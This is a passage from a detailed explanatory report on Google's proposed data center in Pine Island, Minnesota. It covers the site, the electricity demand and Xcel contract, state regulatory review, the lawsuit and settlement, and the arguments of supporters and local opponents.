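# Google's Data Center in Pine Island, Minnesota

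## The site, the companies and the project's status

Google plans to build a data center in Pine Island, a city of about 4,000 people north of Rochester in southeastern Minnesota. A data center is one or more buildings that house computers for storing data and running online services, along with their electrical and cooling equipment. Google announced the location in February 2026. A judge stopped construction in May. In October, the city, the developer and an environmental group settled the lawsuit that led to the order by agreeing to a new environmental review. State regulators still have to decide separately on the electricity supply.

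### The announcement and the purpose of the facility

Google and Xcel Energy, the utility that would supply the power, announced the project on 24 February 2026. In Google's announcement, *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals*, Briana Kobor (2026), the company's head of energy market innovation, promised that Google would pay all the costs of its electric service. Under the contract, Xcel would add 1,900 megawatts of wind, solar and battery capacity to its grid. Google also pledged $50 million toward a network of smaller batteries across Xcel's system.

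The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that the announcement followed a year of behind-the-scenes work, including lobbying over state tax breaks and data center rules. People in Pine Island had known about a development on the site for some time, but residents told MPR News, in *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026), that they learned of Google's role only after the city council had approved the original environmental study.

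Kobor's announcement does not mention artificial intelligence, but some coverage calls the project an AI data center, and AI is one of its stated purposes. In a public information sheet, Xcel Energy (2026) quoted Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, as saying the agreement "supports our goal of expanding AI and cloud capabilities". The sheet also lists four Google products that the facility would support: Workspace (Google's email and office software), Search, YouTube and Maps. Neither company specified in its announcement how much of the computing would go to AI. The product list gives little indication, since Google now builds AI models into Search and Workspace.

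### The site

The land lies in Goodhue County, northeast of the city, on the east side of U.S. Highway 52. Part of it is inside the city and part is in neighboring Pine Island Township. Xcel Energy's *Application for Route Permit for the North Rochester to Skyway* (2026), which the utility filed jointly with a Google subsidiary, puts the area at about 482 acres. Other accounts give 480 or 485.

Ryan Companies, a Minneapolis developer, is preparing the land as a technology park under the name Project Skyway. The city studied two versions of the park in an Alternative Urban Areawide Review (AUAR), a Minnesota procedure for examining the possible development of a whole area at once. In one version, data centers and research facilities would fill most of the site. The other would mix such uses with light industry, which includes printing, materials testing and warehousing.

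Reports put the first building at 250,000 square feet, a little under six acres of floor space. If it has a single story, it would cover roughly one percent of the site. The first building is therefore a poor guide to what the whole site might eventually hold.

The location has an electrical advantage because Xcel already runs a substation just across the highway. A substation is a yard of transformers and switches where power changes voltage or passes from one line to another. Xcel proposes to enlarge this ten-acre North Rochester substation by about 11.3 acres and run a line about 1.2 miles from it, over Highway 52, to four smaller substations that Google would build, own and operate. The line would carry two circuits at 345 kilovolts, a voltage used to move power in bulk, on steel structures 100 to 180 feet tall. Minnesota ordinarily requires a utility to obtain a certificate of need before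 it builds a line of this voltage and length, but this line is exempt because it would serve a single customer at a single location.

Other grid construction may reach the same substation. A proposal called PowerOn Midwest includes a 765-kilovolt line from Pleasant Valley to North Rochester. Carol Overland, a critic of the data center who blogs about utility regulation, grants in *Data Ctr TOP SECRET Xcel post* (2026) that this line is not meant directly for the data center, but argues that some of its power would reach the substation that feeds the site. Her argument is about how electricity flows through a connected grid, and it leaves open whether the line would be built without Google.

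### How much power it would use

Writing about the project often uses two units. A megawatt measures the rate at which a plant supplies electricity or a customer uses it, and a megawatt-hour is the amount supplied or used at a rate of one megawatt for one hour. Battery builders have to give both numbers. In July 2026 the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission approved a battery in Martin County rated at 150 megawatts and 600 megawatt-hours, according to its newsletter *Updated DER and EV Data Resources Available*. That battery can run at full power for four hours before it is empty.

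For scale, Minnesota's electricity use averaged 7,500 megawatts in 2024, and its peak capacity was about 18,000 megawatts, according to a presentation for the State of Minnesota (Wyckoff, 2026).

Published figures for Project Skyway's demand include 750, 780, nearly 1,000 and 2,700 megawatts. Figures for a project built in phases can differ this much because some cover only the first buildings and others cover the full site. But Google and Xcel gave no demand figures in their February announcements, so it would be a guess to assign the lower numbers to a first phase and the highest to the finished park. The 1,900 megawatts that the companies did publicize is the capacity of the wind, solar and battery projects that Xcel would add, not the data center's demand.

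A data center drawing 750 megawatts around the clock would use about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year, or a tenth of Minnesota's 2024 consumption. At 2,700 megawatts, it would use about 23.7 million megawatt-hours, or 36 percent. Actual use would be lower if the computers sometimes ran at less than full load.

The public has no settled number for the project's expected demand because, under Minnesota practice, a utility may ask to keep a customer's estimate confidential as a trade secret. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission lists demand estimates among the details that may stay nonpublic. In its lawsuit, the nonprofit Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA) complained that Google had not disclosed the project's size or its projected energy and water use, according to MPR News.

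The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission treats any new Xcel customer of 100 megawatts or more as "very large". The data center clearly falls in this legal category, because even the lowest figure given for its power demand is more than seven times that threshold.

### The companies and the regulators

Google would use the data center, but its subsidiary Echo Zone LLC signed the electricity contract with Xcel and is Xcel's co-applicant for the power line. Large companies commonly set up a separate company for a single project. Google has done the same for a second data center it proposes in Hermantown, in northeastern Minnesota, where its subsidiary Harmony Group LLC has a contract with the utility Minnesota Power.

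Northern States Power Company, which trades as Xcel Energy and serves 1.5 million electricity customers in Minnesota, would own the new line and the enlarged North Rochester substation. Ryan Companies is acquiring the land rights needed within the site for the line and Google's substations. The City of Pine Island carried out the original environmental review and granted the local approvals. Under the October settlement, the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency (MPCA) will supervise the new review.

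The Public Utilities Commission (PUC) decides whether the electricity contract may take effect. It has this authority because, under Minnesota's system, households and businesses in Xcel's territory cannot switch to another electric company. With no competition to hold prices down, the PUC sets them. Xcel submits its costs, other parties challenge them, and the PUC decides which ones Xcel may recover from ratepayers, the customers who pay those costs through their bills.

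In the most recent general decision on Xcel's rates, the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission allowed increases of about $82.9 million (2.3 percent) for 2025 and $127.3 million (3.4 percent) for 2026, according to its *Website updates* of June 2026. Xcel had asked for $353 million for 2025 and a further $137.5 million for 2026.

Unlike everyday expenses, a new power plant or line is funded by Xcel's investors, and ratepayers repay them, with a return, over the decades the equipment lasts. The PUC decides which assets earn that return. In July 2026 it refused Xcel a return on a prepaid pension asset because the company had not proved that shareholders had funded it. For fuel, Xcel charges customers according to a forecast and settles the difference afterward. Also in July 2026, the PUC approved a refund of $131.8 million because Xcel had collected too much for fuel in 2025.

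A data center strains this system because a utility has to build for it in advance. If Xcel builds plants and lines for a customer that then closes or uses less power than it reserved, investors still expect repayment, and the remaining ratepayers would likely be asked to pay. Minnesota law is meant to prevent this by requiring that very large customers pay all costs attributable to them. The main dispute over the project's electricity is whether Xcel's contract with Google achieves that.

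### What an electric service agreement is

An electric service agreement is a contract between a regulated utility and a customer that needs a great deal of power, such as a data center, mine, refinery or paper mill. It sets out how much service the customer needs and how the utility will provide it. Because the terms can affect other customers' bills, the two sides cannot put the agreement into effect just by signing it.

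The utility files the agreement with the PUC, the public and other interested parties comment on it, and the commissioners vote at an open meeting to approve, modify or reject it. They consider whether the agreement meets the legal standards and serves the public interest.

Commenters cannot always read the filings they comment on. In June 2026 Xcel and Echo Zone amended their agreement and filed the whole amendment as secret. Xcel Energy (2026) asked that only government agencies see it, saying it consists of negotiated terms. Overland published the notice under a mocking headline. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, later made a similar complaint. His office told the PUC that Xcel had redacted almost all the dollar amounts showing how the deal might affect other customers, MPR News reported in *Ellison* (2026). The PUC's staff and commissioners can read the confidential terms and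 so can still judge the contract, but outsiders cannot easily check the companies' assurances.

### The earlier plan at Becker

Google has been through this process with Xcel before. In 2019 the utility asked the PUC to approve contracts for a Google data center next to its Sherco coal plants in Becker, a city in Sherburne County northwest of Minneapolis. The customer was again a company with an unfamiliar name, Honeycrisp Power LLC. Xcel estimated in *In the Matter of the Petition of Northern States Power Company* that the project would bring at least $600 million in capital investment if it went ahead.

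The PUC approved the contracts. It found them to be in the public interest because the project would bring jobs and economic development, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Minnesota Public Utilities Commission approves agreements for Xcel to provide electric service*. Google abandoned the project in 2022.

So the commissioners had weighed benefits that never arrived, and their approval did not oblige Google to build anything. Xcel evidently has that episode in mind. Bria Shea, Xcel's president in Minnesota, told the Minnesota Star Tribune that the Pine Island contract includes protections in case Google withdraws, such as an exit fee.

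### Dated outline

- **2025:** The Pine Island City Council reviews the possible development of the site through the AUAR, and state lawmakers pass the first ground rules for large data centers.
- **18 February 2026:** Xcel and Echo Zone give PUC staff a draft application for the power line.
- **24 February:** Google and Xcel announce the data center.
- **14 April:** Xcel asks the PUC to approve the electric service agreement (the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Notice of Objection Period* (2026) gives the date as 15 April).
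- **28 April:** Xcel and Echo Zone apply for a route permit for the power line.
- **12 May:** The PUC declares the route application complete, by Overland's account.
- **Late May:** A judge halts construction while MCEA's lawsuit proceeds.
- **By 29 May:** The PUC has approved Xcel's large-load tariff, its standard terms for very large customers, which Wyckoff's presentation of that date describes as approved.
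- **June:** Xcel files the confidential amendment to the agreement.
- **18 August:** The PUC issues a draft route permit for the line.
- **19 August:** Google holds a community celebration in Pine Island and announces further money for the school district, with the project still on hold, as MPR News reported in *Google launches a charm offensive in 2 Minnesota towns* (2026).
- **4 September:** The PUC gives notice of public hearings on the draft route permit.
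- **1 October:** The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Ellison's office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency* (2026), announces its comments to the PUC, arguing that Xcel has not shown the agreement to be reasonable or lawful.
- **28 October:** The city council votes unanimously for the settlement that ends the lawsuit.
- **Early December:** No PUC ruling on the electric service agreement has surfaced.

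### Which approvals the project has

The project keeps the approvals that Pine Island gave it before the lawsuit. Peter Fitzgerald, a senior vice president at Ryan Companies, told MPR News that they "remain in place" under the settlement, and he called the new arrangement "a clear path forward". But Google and Ryan must first analyze the project's water and energy use, noise and light, and then write a plan to reduce the effects. Nobody may build the data center until both the city and the MPCA approve that plan.

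The electricity contract also lacks approval. In the summer the PUC listed 8 September as the end of the comment period, but the attorney general's office described its 1 October filing as initial comments, so the schedule appears to have slipped. Google needs a PUC ruling for Xcel as well as approval of the mitigation plan, because the question of who pays for the power is separate from the bar on construction.

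The power line is further along. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Skyway 345 kV Transmission Line Project* page shows a draft permit and a hearing notice from early September, but no final permit. Minnesota law gives the commission six months to decide after it finds an application complete, with an extension of up to three months for good cause or with the applicant's consent. Counting from 12 May, the ordinary deadline fell in mid-November 2026 and the extended one falls in mid-February 2027. Xcel would also need the Minnesota Department of Transportation's permission to string the line across Highway 52.

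## The case for building it

The project's supporters want it for different reasons. Google wants computing capacity and clean power, Xcel wants a large new customer, Pine Island wants a bigger tax base, and the Rochester Area Chamber of Commerce wants jobs for the region. One of these arguments can be right and another wrong. For instance, the electricity contract could be good for Xcel's customers even if the data center is a bad deal for the town.

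### Google: a customer that pays for clean power

Google argues that a customer of its size can finance improvements that the grid would otherwise get later or not at all. This is its reply to the main worry about data centers and electricity, which is that companies will use a great deal of it and leave others to pay for the equipment. Google's contract includes a Clean Energy Accelerator Charge, through which the company pays toward new wind, solar and storage. Kobor traces the charge's structure to a tariff that Google developed with NV Energy, a Nevada utility. According to Fortune (2026), Google may choose its own mix of clean sources so long as it covers the cost and passes none of it on to Minnesota residents.

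A utility that wants to try an unproven battery ordinarily has to persuade regulators that households should help pay for it. Google's energy mix includes an iron-air battery, which stores energy by rusting and un-rusting iron and can discharge for about 100 hours. If Google covers the extra cost, Xcel can try the technology at full scale without putting households at risk of paying for a failure, and other utilities can learn from the result.

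The battery also suits Google's goal of running on carbon-free energy at every hour by 2030. An hourly goal is harder to meet than an annual one, because a company can't count surplus wind power bought in a breezy month against a calm month. A data center keeps running through windless nights, and storage that lasts for days helps to fill those gaps. According to Fortune, installation is planned for 2028, two years before Google's deadline.

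Google also claims to strengthen the grid, since the smaller batteries it has pledged to help fund could serve other customers too.

All this is a good reason for Minnesotans to prefer a data center that pays for clean power over one that does not. It is a weaker reason to prefer the project to no data center at all, because the data center would draw power from the same grid that the new plants supply.

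### Xcel: more sales to share the fixed costs

Xcel's argument for the data center concerns its effect on other customers' bills. A utility has to pay for its lines, substations and power plants however much customers use them, and it recovers much of that money through a charge on each unit of electricity. Suppose these fixed costs come to $1 billion a year and existing customers use 10 million megawatt-hours. Recovering the costs then takes a charge of $100 per megawatt-hour. If a new customer pays every cost it adds and contributes another $50 million toward the existing system, the charge for everyone else falls to $95. If its payments fall $50 million short of the costs it adds, the charge rises to $105.

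If Google paid only the costs it added, other customers' bills would stay the same, so a promise that it will cover those costs is not yet a promise of savings. Xcel's executives have made both claims. Shea told the Minnesota Star Tribune that current customers would not see higher rates. Bob Frenzel, Xcel's chairman and chief executive, went further in a June interview with Hale (2026), a reporter for the energy news service Platts, predicting that regular Minnesota customers would save about $1.5 billion over 15 years.

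Hale also raised the possibility that the demand would never arrive. JPMorgan had found from satellite images that construction had not started on roughly 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for completion in 2027. Frenzel answered that most contracts with data centers include minimum payments, so a utility building for them is "largely protected from the cost side of this". Xcel's public materials are less cautious in their wording, and the remaining risk depends on the terms of each contract.

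Frenzel also presents the deal as one Xcel can repeat in other states. On an earnings call on 30 April, Xcel's leaders called it a model for the large-load tariffs they will pursue in Colorado, Texas, New Mexico and Wisconsin, Utility Dive reported. The company had already filed a tariff in Colorado with long contracts, termination fees, credit requirements and incremental cost tests, which compare what a new customer would pay with the extra cost of serving it. Xcel has a strong commercial interest in the model. In April it had 2,000 megawatts of data centers under contract or construction, and it hoped to sign contracts for another 6,000 by the end of 2027. Frenzel called the deal a model while Minnesota's regulators were still considering it, so his claim rests on the contract's design rather than its results.

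Expiring federal tax credits are also an argument for moving quickly. Brian Van Abel, Xcel's chief financial officer, said on the same call that the company would build the wind and solar first to capture those credits. The battery can wait because the credits for storage last longer. A long delay in Minnesota could presumably make the wind and solar projects more expensive, though Van Abel did not say so.

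Xcel Energy plans to finish retiring its Sherco coal plants by the end of 2030, and it notes that the capacity Google would fund is close to the coal capacity it is closing. However, wind farms produce less electricity than coal plants of equal capacity, so the comparison overstates what the new projects would contribute.

### Pine Island and Ryan Companies: tax base and investment

The land is mostly farm fields, with four houses. The city expects the project to bring in tens of millions of dollars in new property tax revenue, and says Google and Ryan Companies would pay for all the infrastructure it requires. When the City of Pine Island (2026) announced Google as the first tenant, Mayor David Friese called the investment "transformational" and presented it as the result of the council's years of work to attract businesses and widen the tax base.

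City officials had explained their reasoning more formally three weeks earlier, in a draft resolution for the City of Pine Island's *City Council Special Meeting* (2026). The resolution would grant a tax abatement, under which the city collects property tax on the new development and returns part of it to the company operating there. According to the draft, the benefits would exceed the cost of the abatement. They include the tax revenue, the business that employees and vendors would bring, annual payments to the city and the school district over 28 years, and new sewers, water mains and paving that would open more land to development.

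The draft also says these gains would come "without any financial risk to the City", because the city would never advance money for the project and would pay each rebate only out of taxes it had already received. This protects the city's cash, but it doesn't show whether the council could have kept more of the tax.

Ryan Companies, the developer, makes a similar case in its *Pine Island Industrial Planned Unit Development Submittal Narrative*, a request for zoning rules tailored to the site. The company promises jobs that pay more than the local average, a larger tax base and expanded infrastructure. It describes a first phase with a data center of about 300,000 square feet and an office building a tenth that size. The data center would be somewhat larger than the one in press reports. The rest of the project would follow over 10 to 15 years, depending on the market.

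Ryan wanted permission for a long list of uses, from data centers and laboratories to warehouses and a technical college, because a developer filling so large a site over more than a decade cannot know who the later tenants will be, and overly strict rules could exclude good ones. That flexibility also makes it harder to predict how the finished park would affect its surroundings.

### The Rochester chamber's endorsement

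In October 2026 the Rochester Area Chamber of Commerce, the second largest chamber in the state, formally backed the project. Rochester is about 15 miles south of Pine Island, and the chamber's president, Ryan Parsons, argued in MPR News' *Rochester Area Chamber of Commerce voices support for controversial Pine Island data center* (2026) that the whole region's economy would benefit from the capital investment and the new jobs, most of them in construction. He expects the data center, with a permanent staff of a little over 100, to become Pine Island's second largest employer after the Land O'Lakes dairy plant. He also thinks a growing community will need this kind of investment.

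The chamber's endorsement shows that support extends beyond the companies in the deal and the city that negotiated with them. But the chamber, as a regional business group, counts gains across the whole region. Rochester contractors and shops could benefit while the noise and construction traffic stayed in Pine Island, so the chamber's case does not by itself address the concerns of residents near the site.

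### What the argument assumes

The supporters' case depends on Google paying all the costs, but they describe those costs differently. Kobor promises that Google will pay everything associated with its electric service. Xcel Energy's information sheet refers to all costs "to connect or expand the grid" for that service. The City of Pine Island mentions all the electricity the data center uses, plus any new grid infrastructure or development costs. The contract's terms matter more than these summaries, because a contract could satisfy Xcel's wording and still leave other customers paying part of the cost of, for example, running an older power plant for longer.

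How much the project cleans up the grid also depends on whether Xcel would have built the new wind, solar and storage without Google. Hale calls them incremental, but Xcel has other reasons to build. It is closing coal plants, some tax credits are about to expire, and its long-term plan calls for 12,000 megawatts of new wind, solar, storage and gas across its territory between 2026 and 2030. If Xcel would have built some of Google's share anyway, Google's funding might still save ratepayers money, but the project would do less to clean up the grid than its supporters claim.

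Supporters assume that good design and enforceable limits can keep the environmental harm acceptable. The City of Pine Island says the data center would use air for cooling and need water only for uses such as bathrooms and kitchens. Ryan Companies offers to keep 35 percent of the development green, more than the 25 percent that city code requires, to replace each significant tree it removes, and to build ponds that release stormwater no faster than it runs off the land now. The company also asked the city to apply the state's noise limits only to normal operation, which would exempt emergency generators, scheduled maintenance and testing. The review required by the October settlement gives supporters a chance to show that such measures are enough.

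Finally, the local gains have to exceed what the public gives up, which depends largely on what would happen without the tax abatement. The developer and the operator both declare in the draft agreement that the project would not be economically feasible in the foreseeable future without the city's help. If they are right, the city loses little by returning part of a tax it would not otherwise have collected, but if they would have built anyway, every rebate is money the city could have kept. The companies have an interest in saying they need the help, and a small city is poorly placed to check.

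### How Google has sought support

In August 2026, Google held events in Pine Island and Hermantown to make its case in person. Both projects were in doubt. The lawsuit had stopped work at Pine Island. In Hermantown, Google still needed the city council's approval, and opposition had grown after someone leaked recordings of senior officials mocking the data center's opponents.

Google and Ryan Companies put up posters about the project and its benefits in the Pine Island Cheese Co. building, beside the park. MPR News photographed one resident, 22-year-old Megan Post, who had come to the celebration to protest in a homemade T-shirt.

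Google has also offered local schools about $25 million over 20 years if the project goes ahead. In the city's announcement, Superintendent Barry Schmidt welcomed the partnership and spoke of joining "responsible economic growth with educational innovation". The draft abatement agreement provides for contributions to the district to make up for sales tax revenue lost through the state's exemption for data centers, so at least some of the money for schools would be compensation rather than a gift.

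Parsons urges opponents to learn more about the project and says Google and Ryan have been very willing to answer questions. Critics reply that this openness came late, after local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and the companies had planned in secret for months or years. Residents who get answers now have still lost the chance to object before the early decisions were made.

Some people who accepted Google's invitation to ask questions still left with doubts. MPR News' *Data centers in Minnesota* (2026) describes an earlier open house in Hermantown, where a resident named Bret Reuter called the information helpful and said he appreciated the company's efforts. But he feared that the data center there, which a different utility would supply, could eventually push up electric rates, and he wanted Google to pledge to pay for any increase in other customers' bills. In Pine Island,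 Google has promised only to pay the costs of its own service.

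## The cases for stricter terms and for refusal

Reuter wanted a firmer promise from Google, which the company could give. Many critics of the Pine Island project also want firmer promises, while others want no data center there on any terms. News reports tend to call both groups opponents, which was accurate enough while both wanted construction stopped. But the new environmental review could satisfy the critics who want better terms and still end with a data center beside the town.

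### Building it only with disclosure and binding terms

MCEA, the nonprofit that sued over the original review, accepts that the project might turn out to be good. In *Google's Data Centers Could Reshape Minnesota. Here's What We Still Don't Know*, MCEA's chief executive, Kathryn Hoffman (2026), welcomed the wind, solar and batteries Google had announced a month earlier. She also asked whether they would meet all of the data center's demand, whether they would be running before it opened, and what would happen if Google changed its mind. She wants the city to commission an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of a specific project. If the clean energy makes the data center good for the climate, she writes, the study will show it.

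MCEA asked for much the same in court. It wanted a judge to order more environmental review and to halt permits and construction until the review was complete (Joy Anderson, 2026, *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases*).

Hoffman objects that Google's pledges are voluntary. She calls it "insufficient to bank on corporate benevolence" and wants regulators to test the clean energy commitments and make them enforceable through permits. Google's history in Minnesota partly supports her argument, since the company dropped its Becker data center after the PUC had approved the power contracts.

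She also wants the legislature to pause data center development for two years. MCEA is tracking more than twenty proposals for very large data centers in Minnesota, and it estimates that ten of them would use as much energy as all of the state's 2.3 million households. A city that reviews only its own project has no reason to consider the projects' combined effects. During the pause, the state would study those effects and work out rules, which Hoffman thinks should include a permit for heavy water use and a ban on nondisclosure agreements during environmental review.

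A two-year pause would affect Google much like a refusal while it lasted, and it might cost Xcel some of the expiring tax credits for wind and solar. By June, activists had accepted that the legislature would not enact a pause in its 2026 session, according to the Sierra Club's *Support Local Data Center Activists* (2026).

On electricity costs, the state attorney general's office likewise wants proof that Xcel's contract with Google is reasonable and lawful. Xcel could satisfy the office with fuller disclosure, better terms or both, without anyone canceling the data center.

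Some local critics' objections are also conditional. In *THE DATA SAYS*, Pam Altendorf (2025), a Republican state representative, wrote that she was "not against data centers" but worried about the speed of the proposals and wanted more local input. She had heard arguments on both sides from constituents. A Pine Island resident named Melissa wrote to the Minnesota House in support of a bill to stop cities from signing nondisclosure agreements that keep information from the public. She argued that local government depends on public trust, an argument that would apply equally to other developments, such as a warehouse.

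A petition titled *Stop the Pine Island Hyperscale Data Center Until the Community is Heard* acknowledges that economic development matters but asks the council for a pause, a full environmental review and public forums. It also asks for "community consent", which goes further than the other requests because a city can hold forums, listen carefully and still approve a project that most attendees dislike.

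### Keeping it out of Pine Island

Other residents want the project stopped permanently. Their group, Stop the Pine Island Data Center, organizes through Facebook, holds gatherings and urges people to attend council meetings. An earlier petition, *No Data Center in Pine Island, MN!*, started on 13 September 2025, calls on local leaders to take every legal, regulatory and policy step needed to stop the development. At one point it had 642 signatures, a large number for a city of 4,000. The total is not a count of residents, though, because some commenters gave addresses in Rochester and Eau Claire.

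Size is a large part of the objection. One of the two plans in the city's study allowed for up to 3 million square feet of data center, or about 750 square feet per resident, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit challenges Pine Island's scrutiny of data center* (2025). Google's own plans start smaller, on about 88 acres, with possible expansion to more than 400, according to MPR News' *Across Minnesota, opposition to data centers* (2026). The later phases matter as much as the first to people who live nearby, because a house beside an 88-acre campus could end up beside one several times as large.

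The nearest neighborhood is about 1,300 feet from the site, and some farmhouses are closer. *Building an AI Data Center in Pine Island, Minnesota* (The Paris Review, 2026) describes a meeting of about twenty opponents in the backyard of Rod Lanners, who is 74 and has lived in the city for more than fifty years. His house overlooks the site, and he would apparently be able to hear the data center hum. Some guests talked about selling their homes, if anyone would buy them, and one woman's advice was to "get out before they start digging".

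The petitioners also want to protect farmland, which they say has been the town's backbone for generations, because "destruction of farmland can't be undone." Rev. David Derksen, who moved to Pine Island for its small-town charm, told the Post Bulletin that the project would turn the city "from an agricultural small town to an industrial one". He spoke just after Google's February announcement, which had not eased his concerns, according to the excerpt in Ground News' *Google news does little to ease concerns* (2026).

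The argument for preserving farmland is a serious one about what kind of place Pine Island should be, but refusing Google would not necessarily keep the land in crops. The city's other plan for the site was a mix of technology and light industry, and Ryan Companies could look for different tenants. Opponents who care most about the fields would have to stop the whole technology park.

MCEA has warned that data centers could deplete groundwater and affect private and municipal wells, and one commenter on the petition feared for the area's aquifers. Five months later, Google said it would cool the computers with air. If that design becomes a binding condition, there is much less reason to fear a huge draw on local wells. Residents have also raised concerns about low-frequency noise and the diesel backup generators. Air cooling does less to address these, and its fans could add to the noise.

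Distrust of the people who made the decision underlies all of these objections. In MPR News' *Pine Island officials weigh next steps in a proposed hyperscale data center*, Aubree Derksen, who lives within a mile of the site and helped found the local opposition, said residents had asked to be involved and were "repeatedly being ignored". She testified to the Minnesota House that residents had known about the project for four months before the city approved it in January 2026, compared with more than two years for the city and the developer.

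Elizabeth Howard, the city administrator, defended the nondisclosure agreement that kept Google's name out of the discussion. She told GovTech that the developer could not have talked about a possible user without one. But Chaska refused to sign one with another data center company, and their talks continued. Pine Island might have lost Google by refusing to sign, though Chaska's experience makes that less certain.

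### Which objections better terms could meet

MCEA and the attorney general's office would have little left to object to at Pine Island if the MPCA's review found that the noise at the nearest houses would be acceptable, the city required air cooling, and the PUC approved a contract that protected other customers. MCEA would still want statewide rules, and Lanners would still look out on a data center.

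Conditions work best on harms that someone can measure and limit. A permit can cap noise, restrict water use or set hours for testing generators, but it cannot preserve a field that a company builds on. Conditions might partly protect home prices, because a quieter building might worry buyers less, but the October settlement does not require the companies to analyze property values.

Distrust also makes conditions less attractive. In written testimony to the Minnesota House about Pine Island, one person said of data center developers and their customers, "They lie at every opportunity." Someone who believes that has little reason to accept a mitigation plan written by Google and Ryan Companies, even a strict one. State supervision may help, since the MPCA had no part in the earlier secrecy, but it would not make up for the long period when the city and the developer planned without residents.

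The October settlement satisfied both MCEA and the developer because MCEA had sued for a better study and the developer could accept one. MPR News reported that Hoffman called it a win because a state agency would review a Minnesota data center for the first time. Ryan Companies was glad to keep the city's earlier approvals. Members of Stop the Pine Island Data Center, who waited outside the council meeting that evening, got a delay and another chance to object.

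The Sierra Club points to a refusal elsewhere in Minnesota, in Nobles County, where the board denied a zoning change that a 640-acre project needed. Pine Island's council approved its project in January 2026 over the objections of an organized local group, so opponents there now have to get that approval reversed or block the project.

The two camps also overlap. The 2025 petition demands an end to the project, but it also pledges not to let the project proceed "without a guarantee that it will benefit the local community". Some signers might accept such a guarantee. Not everyone in town has a strong view. When the Paris Review's essayist asked drinkers at the Pine Island Sports Bar, most were ambivalent, and two said they had bigger things to worry about, such as work and children.

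### From council meetings to the ballot

The dispute intensified after the council granted a conditional use permit in January 2026, which allowed construction under set conditions. At a meeting in April, a resident told the council that it was not too late to stop the project, and the session became so tense that members called a recess. In June the council limited public comment to a total of 20 minutes and banned name-calling, according to FOX 9's *Pine Island City Council adopts new public input policy*. The rules may have made meetings calmer, but they were unlikely to win over people who already felt ignored.

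Mayor David Friese resigned the same week, before the end of his third term. FOX 9 reported that he resigned after the clash with residents, but Friese wrote in his resignation letter, published by the Rochester radio station KROC-AM, that his growing responsibilities at work were taking attention away from the city. Brandi Veith Staloch, a council member who called the data center "an amazing opportunity for the community", became interim mayor and ran for a full two-year term.

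Margaret Sullivan, a Twin Cities activist, had been urging opponents elsewhere to run for local office. She told the Sierra Club that even a losing candidate could force a public debate. At least three people in Pine Island ran because they opposed the current proposal. One was Mark Lang, a corporate pilot and first-time candidate who spent his afternoons knocking on doors.

Lang beat Mayor Veith Staloch, who supported the project, with two-thirds of the vote on 3 November, according to MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026). The result does not clearly show that voters wanted the project refused. "A lot of people aren't really against data centers," Lang said afterward, adding that residents were mainly angry at being "left out of the loop".

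The council race was less one-sided. Tosca Wohl, who campaigned against the data center, won one of the two open seats. Delana Weis, who had voted for the project as a council member, and Dominick Pahl, who also supported it, tied for the other with 711 votes each. Weis kept her seat by winning a coin flip on 12 November, according to MPR News' *Tiebreaking coin flip gives Pine Island City Council seat to Delana Weis* (2026).

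### What the new mayor and council can do

Lang's stated views put him closer to the people who want better terms than to those who want no data center. He has said he does not oppose the data center or artificial intelligence in general, but he objects to how opaquely the city and the companies developed the project. During the campaign he also questioned its environmental impact and its closeness to town. He told MPR News that residents felt "betrayed, let down" and believed the city should have held a vote or at least given them some say.

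Those remarks suggest that as mayor he would push for more openness. They don't indicate how he would vote on a mitigation plan that the MPCA considered adequate, though many of his supporters may expect him to vote no.

That vote is the council's main remaining power over construction, because under the settlement both the city and the MPCA must approve the plan. Before either decides, there will be a public comment period, with notices mailed to every address in Pine Island's zip code. Lang could use that period to give residents some of the input they didn't have the first time.

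He could not block the plan alone. The council's earlier 5–0 vote for the project suggests that the mayor votes alongside four members. If so, Lang and Wohl would need a third vote to reject the plan. The city's approvals from before the settlement also still stand, and turning down a sound plan only because the council disliked the project would probably lead to another lawsuit, this time from the developer.

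The council has no vote on the electricity contract. If Lang and his colleagues wanted stronger protection against higher power bills, they would have to ask the PUC for it, like anyone else.

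## What the electricity contract requires of Google

The contract before the PUC runs for 15 years, according to MPR News. Over that time Google, through its subsidiary Echo Zone, would pay for its connection to the grid, the power it uses, and new wind, solar and storage. It would also owe a fee if it left early. Xcel has blacked out many of the details. Xcel's large-load tariff, its standard terms for customers of this size, shows how such provisions usually work, but Google negotiated its own contract, so its numbers could differ.

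### How the tariff bears on the contract

In April 2025 the PUC ordered Xcel to propose a tariff for very large customers, because it worried that other customers might pay for power plants built to serve data centers that never arrived. Xcel Energy filed its proposal, *Large General Time of Day Service* (2025), that July. The commissioners approved a stricter version on 15 May 2026, according to Fresh Energy's *Regulatory statement* (2026). Fresh Energy, a clean energy nonprofit in Minnesota, called the result a "strong framework".

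Google's contract, announced in February and filed in April, predates the approved tariff. Xcel's draft tariff covered only customers who signed a preliminary agreement, such as a term sheet, on or after the tariff's effective date. Unless the PUC changed that wording, Google's contract falls outside the tariff. When it announced the decision, the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (2026) likewise described the terms as safeguards for "future" very large customers.

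This may make little difference. The state's 2025 law on very large customers sets the same goals for an individual contract as for a tariff. Besides making these customers pay their own costs, the PUC must consider how best to keep the state's clean electricity standards on schedule and protect everyone else from stranded costs, which are the unpaid costs of equipment built for a customer that has left or cut its use. The PUC can modify a contract, so it could add the tariff's stricter terms to Google's.

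### Fifteen years, including the build-up

A data center usually takes years to reach full power because the operator installs computers in stages. The tariff therefore allows a ramp period of up to five years, and each contract must list the capacity the customer reserves for each year of the ramp. The ramp period counts toward the 15 years, so a customer that took all five years to ramp up would be committed to only ten years at full capacity.

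Google's proposed contracts for a data center in Michigan would bind the company for longer than its Minnesota contract. They would last 20 years, and the 15 years of guaranteed payments would start only when the project is fully operating, according to Michigan Public's *Nessel doubles down on Google data center concerns* (2026).

The Pine Island contract may not cover everything Google could eventually build there. S&P Global described the deal as supporting a 750-megawatt data center, but the highest published figure for the project is 2,700 megawatts. Under the tariff, a customer that wants more than its contracted capacity must request it, and Xcel can refuse if it lacks the power plants or lines. The customer must also send Xcel a five-year forecast of its electricity use twice a year.

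### Connecting to the grid

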